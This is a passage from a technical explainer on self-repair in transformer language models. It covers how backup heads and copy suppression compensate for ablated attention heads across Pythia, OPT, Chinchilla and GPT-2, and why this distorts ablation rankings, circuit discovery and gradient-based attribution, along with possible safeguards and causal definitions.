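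Matching the deficit equalizes the ablated heads' direct contribution to the answer, but not how much later heads depended on their output. If retrieval heads in larger models supply more information to other heads, the same deficit causes more indirect harm.

### OPT and other kinds of damage

Gupta and colleagues repeated parts of the analysis in Meta's OPT models at 125M, 1.3B, 2.7B and 6.7B parameters. For a deficit of 0.5 logits, the share that remained after copy-suppression release rose with each increase in size. At 6.7B, the remaining deficit was slightly larger than the original because the copy-suppression heads lowered the answer's score a little more than before.

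This replicates the decline in release but not in total repair, because the remaining heads and MLP layers could still have restored the rest. Both the smallest and the largest OPT models kept substantial repair as the researchers removed more heads. Those experiments did not give the two models equal deficits, so they can't be used to compare repair fractions.

The quantization experiment gives OPT results for the total. Gupta and colleagues rounded the retrieval heads' weights to 4 bits, choosing the number of heads in each model to bring the deficit as close as possible to 0.5 logits. They picked the rounding steps to keep the error small, which they had not done in their earlier experiment on Pythia-410M. In OPT, the share of the deficit that reached the output rose from 41% at 125M to 98% at 6.7B. In Pythia, it rose from 55% at 410M to 91% at 12B, with some ups and downs in between.

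The fraction repaired fell from 59% to 2% in OPT and from 45% to 9% in Pythia. However, the deficits were not fully matched. Careful rounding never produced a deficit of 0.5 logits in the 1.4B and 2.8B Pythia models, even with 170 heads quantized at 2.8B, so the comparison uses the largest deficits obtained for these two models.

The repair fraction also depends on the kind of damage, even within one model. Pythia-410M restored about 108% of the loss after ablation but only 45% after careful quantization. Rounding errors change everything a head writes, including information for later heads, so they may cause harm that the deficit doesn't include.

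Pruning gave the least consistent results. Gupta and colleagues zeroed half of the attention heads in each Pythia model, always sparing the copy-suppression heads. Some tests used ordinary random selections that removed at most five of the top ten retrieval heads. Others used "unlucky" selections, found by searching up to 200,000 random selections for the greatest overlap with the top ten. With the unlucky selections, average repair declined with model size but stayed positive. With the ordinary ones, it varied around zero with no consistent trend.

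Pruning half the heads also removes many that would have compensated and others that supply information to the rest of the network. Measured repair can therefore be zero because breakage cancels out some compensation. The results are also in logits, and the deficit varied with the selection of heads. A decline in repair under pruning is therefore weaker evidence of a falling repair fraction than the matched ablations.

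### Size, training and the choice of heads

Larger models in the Pythia suite also had much less training relative to their size. EleutherAI trained every model on about 300 billion tokens, or roughly 730 tokens per parameter at 410M and 25 at 12B. If copy suppression or backup heads develop late in training, a 12B model trained for longer might compensate better.

Saved checkpoints could be used to test whether undertraining explains the weak repair at 12B. After 5,000 steps, Pythia-410M had been trained on about 10 billion tokens, or roughly 25 per parameter, the same ratio as the finished 12B model. If it already repaired most of a matched deficit at that point, undertraining would be a poor explanation. Gupta and colleagues measured standing suppression at this checkpoint but ran no ablations there, so the question remains open.

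Each size also has only one training run. The reported intervals measure variation between prompts, not between models of the same size trained from different random initializations, so the strong response of one head at 1B could be an accident of that run. With only six models, a step between two neighbouring sizes is weak evidence of a general change at that size, although the contrast between the three smallest and the three largest is harder to dismiss as chance.

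Gupta and colleagues also count two copy-suppression heads in every model. A strict version of the test selected only one head at 410M and two at 12B, so they added the highest-scoring others where needed to reach two. Two heads are a much smaller share of the 12B model's 1,440 heads than of the 410M model's 384. If larger models spread suppression over more heads, the study would underestimate their standing suppression and count some of the release as a backup response.

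That would change the explanation of the decline more than the decline itself. Reclassifying a head shifts repair between R and B, but D − H stays the same if the same heads are ablated. The total repair fractions are therefore more reliable than the division into release and backup.

The most serious limit is that the task is narrow and easy. All the prompts come from 30 templates about two people, and every model is close to perfect at choosing between the names. The relation between size and repair might be quite different on harder tasks, where small models perform poorly. A large model could have several ways to reach an answer that a small model can barely produce.

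### Chinchilla 7B and Pythia 6.9B

McGrath and colleagues estimated that the middle layers of Chinchilla 7B had about 70% of their loss restored, more than twice the 32% for Pythia 6.9B. The two models are almost the same size, so size can't explain the gap. The experiments measured different things, so the results don't contradict each other.

In Chinchilla, researchers ablated one attention layer at a time, and only at the last word of the prompt. This left the information at earlier words and all attention heads in later layers intact. In Pythia, Gupta and colleagues zeroed retrieval heads, which could be in several layers, at every word. This could damage information that later heads needed, and it removed some heads that might have compensated.

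The amount of repair measured also depends on the score used. Much of the repair in Chinchilla came from MLP layers that lowered the centred logit of the most likely token less after ablation than before. If such layers also lowered a rival token's logit less, the logit difference used for Pythia would show much less repair.

The tasks also differ, since Chinchilla 7B completed factual statements and Pythia 6.9B chose between two names. The 70% figure is for the layers where compensation was strongest, whereas the Pythia figure is for the retrieval heads with the largest direct contributions, in any layer.

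Including or excluding final normalization makes little difference here. The Chinchilla estimate leaves it out, but in Pythia 6.9B normalization supplied only 0.009 logits of the repair, and excluding it would lower that model's repair fraction from 32% to 31%. It would be useful to apply the same ablation and score to both models, or to ablate whole attention layers in Chinchilla models of several sizes, but no one seems to have done either.

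### Models above 12 billion parameters

There appears to be no published measurement of self-repair (D − H) in a model larger than 12 billion parameters. The nearest evidence comes from Chinchilla 70B, which has 80 layers of 64 heads. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how this model chooses the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*

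They measured every component's direct effect on the correct letter, relative to the average of the four letters A to D. Just 45 components, 32 attention heads and 13 MLP layers, supplied 80% of the total positive effect. They then measured the total effect of each of these 45. Direct and total effects agreed only loosely, and the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects.

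This looks like self-repair, but Lieberum and colleagues did not find a satisfactory explanation. They suggest that later parts of the model may weaken overconfident predictions, which would be a form of erasure. They also mention that combining activations from two prompts, or holding the final normalization fixed, could have distorted the measurements. Some of the total effects for individual letters were confusing, and they suspected backup behaviour as one cause.

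Their experiment also replaced a component's output instead of removing it. They took the output from a question whose answer was, say, C, put it into a run on another question, and measured how much C's score rose. If the component directly added 1 logit to C but the score rose by only 0.6, later components had offset 0.4 logits. This could happen because later components opposed C or because backup heads restored support for the original answer. To tell which, Lieberum and colleagues would have had to measure how each later component's contribution changed, as the study of Chinchilla 7B did.

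Even with such measurements, the multiple-choice task couldn't show how repair changes with size within the Chinchilla family. The 70B model chose the right letter 68% of the time, but the 7B and 1B models did so only 26% and 25% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. Comparing sizes requires a task that all the models can do, which is why IOI sentences were convenient for comparing the Pythia models.

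## How compensation lowers the measured effect of a single head

Suppose that head A adds 2.0 logits to the correct answer. A later head, B, adds only 0.1, but it adds 1.5 once A is gone. If nothing else in the model responds, removing the heads has these effects, in logits:

| Heads removed | D | Compensation from B | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.1 | none | 0.1 |
| A and B | 2.1 | none | 2.1 |

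Ablating A alone understates its contribution by 70% because B compensates for the loss. B itself looks useless when it is the only head ablated. The two single-head effects add up to 0.7 logits, a third of the 2.1 logits lost when both heads are ablated, and the difference of 1.4 logits is B's compensation for A.

Compensation of this kind occurs in GPT-2 Small. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three name movers on IOI sentences, and the logit difference fell by 11%, from 2.57 to 2.29. The combined direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68 logits. Removing the name movers and the backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

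### Ranking errors

The definition of the repair fraction gives a general relation between a head's direct contribution and its measured effect:

H = D × (1 − repair fraction)

Compensation can change how heads rank, because the repair fraction varies a lot between them. If it were the same for every head, ablation would shrink all the effects in proportion and leave their order unchanged. For example, a head C with a direct contribution of 1.0 logit and a repair fraction of 20% has a measured effect of 0.8 logits. It therefore ranks above A, which contributes twice as much but has a measured effect of only 0.6 logits. Any unrepaired head that contributes more than 0.6 logits would also rank above A.

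If repair exceeded 100%, A would appear to harm the answer. Ranking heads by the size of the effect and ignoring its sign would hide this mistake, and A would still look unimportant.

### Automated circuit discovery

Researchers often look for a model's circuit for a task, the small set of components that produces the behaviour. Automated methods typically remove components and keep those whose removal changes the output enough. McGrath and colleagues, who began studying self-repair while working on such a method, warn that ranking components by total effect does not fully reflect the structure of the intact network.

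Suppose a search keeps only heads whose removal causes a loss of at least 0.7 logits. If it tests each head in the intact model, it drops both A and B, and the resulting circuit loses 2.1 logits. Leaving dropped heads out while testing the next one avoids this, but makes the result depend on the order of testing. If the search starts with A, it drops A at a loss of 0.6 logits, then keeps B because removing B now causes a further loss of 1.5. The circuit then contains the backup but not the head that performs the function in the intact model. If the search starts with B, it drops B and keeps A. Working backwards from the output therefore helps in this case, because B comes after A.

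Even a circuit that correctly includes A and leaves out B describes only the intact model. Gong and colleagues tested how well circuits for the IOI task predict the full model's loss when the name movers are removed. The prediction was off by 0.47 logits for a circuit without the backup heads and by 0.30 for the full circuit Wang and colleagues documented.

Searches based on the final output can also miss components in the middle of a computation. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, explains why with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducks because of the boulder and survives because of ducking, but would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, a head can change a later component that matters for the answer without changing the answer.

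Mueller shows what this can hide in Pythia-70M, a very small model. An earlier circuit for continuing numbered lists included a feature that promotes the next item, but nothing that explained how the model computes this feature. Mueller repeated the search with the feature's activation as the target instead of the final prediction, and found a chain of earlier features that detect particular numbers, then sequences of numbers, then increasing sequences. But such searches can return far more components than anyone can interpret.

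### Gradient-based estimates

Ablating every component separately often takes too much compute. Chinchilla 70B has about 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, according to Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) in *AtP*. They study attribution patching, which estimates all the ablation effects on a pair of prompts from two forward passes and one backward pass. It multiplies the change in each component's activation by the gradient, which measures how quickly the output changes when that activation changes slightly.

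Compensation makes gradient-based estimates of a head's total effect sensitive to small errors, because the total can be a small difference between two large numbers. Suppose that removing a head directly lowers the answer's logit by 2.0 and later components restore 1.8, so the true effect is −0.2. If the gradient overstates the compensation by 10%, it gives 1.98 instead of 1.8, and the estimated effect is −0.02, a tenth of the true value.

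Kramár and colleagues reduce this problem with GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. If the model in the example has 12 layers and all the compensation passes through one of them, blocking that layer gives an estimate of 2.0. Blocking the head's own layer gives 0, and blocking each of the other ten gives 0.02. GradDrop divides the sum by 11 instead of 12 to correct for the blocked direct path, which gives 0.2. This equals the true effect only by coincidence, but it is large enough to keep the head in the ranking.

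Kramár and colleagues found evidence of such cancellation in Pythia-12B. They highlighted three neurons whose effects ordinary attribution patching badly underestimated on one pair of prompts about cities and countries. Two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, while the median ratio among components with any direct effect was 0.77. If the direct and total effects have the same sign, the two neurons' ratios correspond to repair fractions of about 81% and 92%. The third neuron had no direct effect, so this kind of cancellation can't explain why the method underestimated its effect.

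The cancellation tends to be specific to a prompt, so averaging over many prompts reduces GradDrop's benefit. GradDrop also doesn't solve the underlying problem, because attribution patching aims to reproduce the total effect, so a perfect estimate for head A would be 0.6 logits. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't count components whose total effect is small because others compensate, though they expect GradDrop to help somewhat with these too.

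Backup heads are even harder to find this way. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup and an irrelevant head can get the same value on any score that measures each component separately in the intact model. In GPT-2 Small, they tested how well such scores separate the eight backup heads from other heads, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Single ablation scored 0.603 and attribution patching with GradDrop scored 0.665. Measuring how much each head's effect grew after the name movers were removed scored 0.941.

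*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) shows that a similar effect can occur inside a single attention head. A head gives each earlier token an attention score and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. Suppose two tokens each have a weight of 0.5 and carry the value 1, while a third has a weight of 0 and carries the value 0. The head's output is 1. Ablating either of the first two scores moves its weight to the other token, so the output stays at 1. The output falls to 0 only if both scores are ablated, because the weight then moves to the third token.

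The gradient for each of the first two scores is also zero, because raising one weight lowers the other by the same amount. Both methods therefore underestimate the effect of earlier components that help determine where the head attends. Edin and colleagues alter the backward pass to approximate the effect of changing several scores at once, and report better results on a standard benchmark for finding circuits. They developed this correction by trial and error, so it approximates joint ablation but can't replace it as a check.

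### Why many rankings survive

These errors matter less if the aim is only to decide which heads belong in a circuit. Rushing and Nanda point out that repair is usually incomplete on general text and that components differ greatly in importance. If one head contributes 2.0 logits and most others contribute 0.02, even 90% repair leaves the large head with a measured effect of 0.2 logits, which is still ten times that of most others.

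This is a good reason not to discard ablation results altogether, but it is weaker for narrow tasks, where Rushing and Nanda note that repair can make up for all of the lost effect or more. When Gupta and colleagues removed a group of retrieval heads on IOI sentences, the three smallest Pythia models they tested recovered the whole loss. A researcher who removed the same group while searching for a circuit would conclude that it was unnecessary. This limit matters because researchers often look for circuits on tasks like this one.

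Compensation can also make a search choose wrongly between two fairly important heads when their measured effects are close to the cutoff. Suppose a search keeps heads whose removal causes a drop of at least 0.5 logits. If a head contributes 0.9 logits and 30% of that is repaired, removing it causes a drop of 0.63, so the search keeps it. If another head contributes 1.1 logits and 60% of that is repaired, removing it causes a drop of only 0.44, so the search discards it even though it contributes more.

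Importance must also be unevenly spread before compensation. A list of total effects can't establish this, because a head that contributes a lot but is almost fully repaired would rank near the bottom. Rushing and Nanda suspected that one head in Pythia-410M was such a head.

### Safeguards and their limits

The easiest precaution is to report direct and total effects together. A researcher would then see that A contributes 2.0 logits directly but that removing it lowers the logit by only 0.6, and would know to investigate the difference. Direct effects are easy to compute for every component at once, but they miss components that only supply information to later ones. Reporting both effects would still not reveal B, because both of its effects are small in the intact model.

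Rushing and Nanda suggest freezing the normalization factors at their original values, which removes the passive rescaling described earlier. When Gong and colleagues did this in GPT-2 Small, about 80% of the growth in the backup heads' ablation effects remained, so most of it did not come from rescaling. But freezing normalization doesn't stop other heads from responding. In the example, the measured effect of ablating A would still be only 0.6 logits. The result also no longer predicts the effect of deleting the head from the real model, where the normalization does change.

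Avoiding zero ablation also limits the rescaling, although Ahmad and colleagues showed that the dose still varies between prompts. A better replacement for A's output doesn't prevent compensation, however. If B responds to the absence of the information that A normally supplies, it will respond to any replacement that lacks this information.

The same applies to Li and Janson's optimal ablation, which replaces a component's output with the constant that does the least damage. Later components can still respond while that constant is being chosen, so the method could select one that triggers more compensation from the backup heads. This would make A's measured effect even smaller.

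Path patching changes a head's output only along chosen routes through the model. Changing only the route from A to the output would show a loss of 2.0 logits. If B reads A's output directly, changing only the route from A to B would show a gain of 1.4. This separates A's direct effect from B's response, but the researcher has to choose the right routes, and the number of possible routes grows rapidly with the number of layers in between. In the Pythia models, cutting the direct route from the retrieval heads to the backup heads produced little response, so testing that route alone would have missed the compensation.

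The most direct way to measure a hidden contribution is to remove the head while holding the responding heads at their original outputs. With B held at 0.1, removing A produces the full drop of 2.0 logits. Gong and colleagues held the eight backup heads in GPT-2 Small fixed while removing the name movers, and the logit difference fell by another 0.57. This raised the measured effect of the name movers from 0.28 to about 0.85 logits.

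That increase is only about half of the 1.11 logits that the backup heads had added to their direct contribution. Other components probably compensated once the backup heads could not, as the copy-suppression heads seem to have done in Pythia-1B. Holding fixed a few components known to respond may therefore not recover the full contribution. This intervention may also do damage itself, so Gupta and colleagues checked for damage by applying it to heads that had responded little.

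As a researcher holds more of the later components at their original outputs, the measurement moves from the total effect towards the direct effect. Holding all of them and the normalization fixed leaves only the direct effect. No intermediate choice of what to hold fixed measures the head's true importance.

### Whether a replaceable head is a cause

McGrath and colleagues ask whether responsibility for an output belongs to the component that produced it or to those that would have compensated for its loss. The usual test for a cause is whether the outcome would have been different without it. A head fails this test if other components fully compensate for its loss, even if the head supplied the answer. McGrath and colleagues suggest that Joseph Halpern's framework of actual causality may help, but they don't apply it.

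Halpern's 2016 definition allows a more careful comparison. Roughly, an event is a cause of an outcome if changing the event would prevent the outcome while some other variables keep their actual values. The cause must also contain no unnecessary parts.

Suppose that the figures for A and B are contributions to the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", and that everything else contributes −1.2. The total is 0.9, which favors "Mary". When A is removed, head B compensates and the total is 0.3, which still favors "Mary". But if B keeps its actual contribution of 0.1, removing A lowers the total to −1.1, which favors "John". Under the definition, A is therefore a cause of the model favoring "Mary". B is not a cause, because removing it while A keeps its actual contribution leaves a total of 0.8. This test is the same as holding a responder at its original output.

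Edin and colleagues illustrate redundancy with the computer scientist Judea Pearl's example of a firing squad. Two soldiers shoot a prisoner, and either shot alone would kill him. Preventing one shot doesn't save the prisoner, so testing each soldier separately suggests that neither caused the death. Halpern's definition treats the two shots together as the cause and each shot as part of it. A and B differ from the soldiers because B is held in reserve. Heads that do the same work at the same time are more like the soldiers.

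The definition is less satisfying when a later component cancels a head's contribution. Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the logit difference in favor of "Mary", a neuron responds by subtracting 2.0, and everything else contributes 0.5. The difference is 0.5 with or without the head, because the neuron stops subtracting when the head is removed. If the neuron instead keeps subtracting 2.0 after the head is removed, the difference falls to −1.5. The head therefore counts as a cause of the model's answer under the definition, even though it made no difference to the score. Before drawing conclusions from this kind of test, a researcher needs to know whether the later component was lowering the answer's score in the intact model.

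Whether A is a cause also depends on the outcome being explained. If everything else contributed 3.0 logits instead of −1.2, the model would prefer "Mary" even without A or B, so neither would be a cause of that preference. But A would still be a cause of the logit difference exceeding 5.

Some methods instead divide the joint effect between heads. Neuron Shapley, which Ghorbani and Zou developed, averages a component's effect over many combinations of other components. Removing A lowers the output by 0.6 logits when B is present and by 2.0 when B is gone, so A's average is 1.3. B's average is 0.8. These shares add up to the joint effect of 2.1, but B's share includes an effect that B has only when A is missing.

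The best measure depends on its purpose. To explain how the intact model produced its answer, a researcher should count A's full contribution of 2.0 logits. Someone deciding whether to delete A should use 0.6 logits, which is what the model will lose as long as B stays in place.
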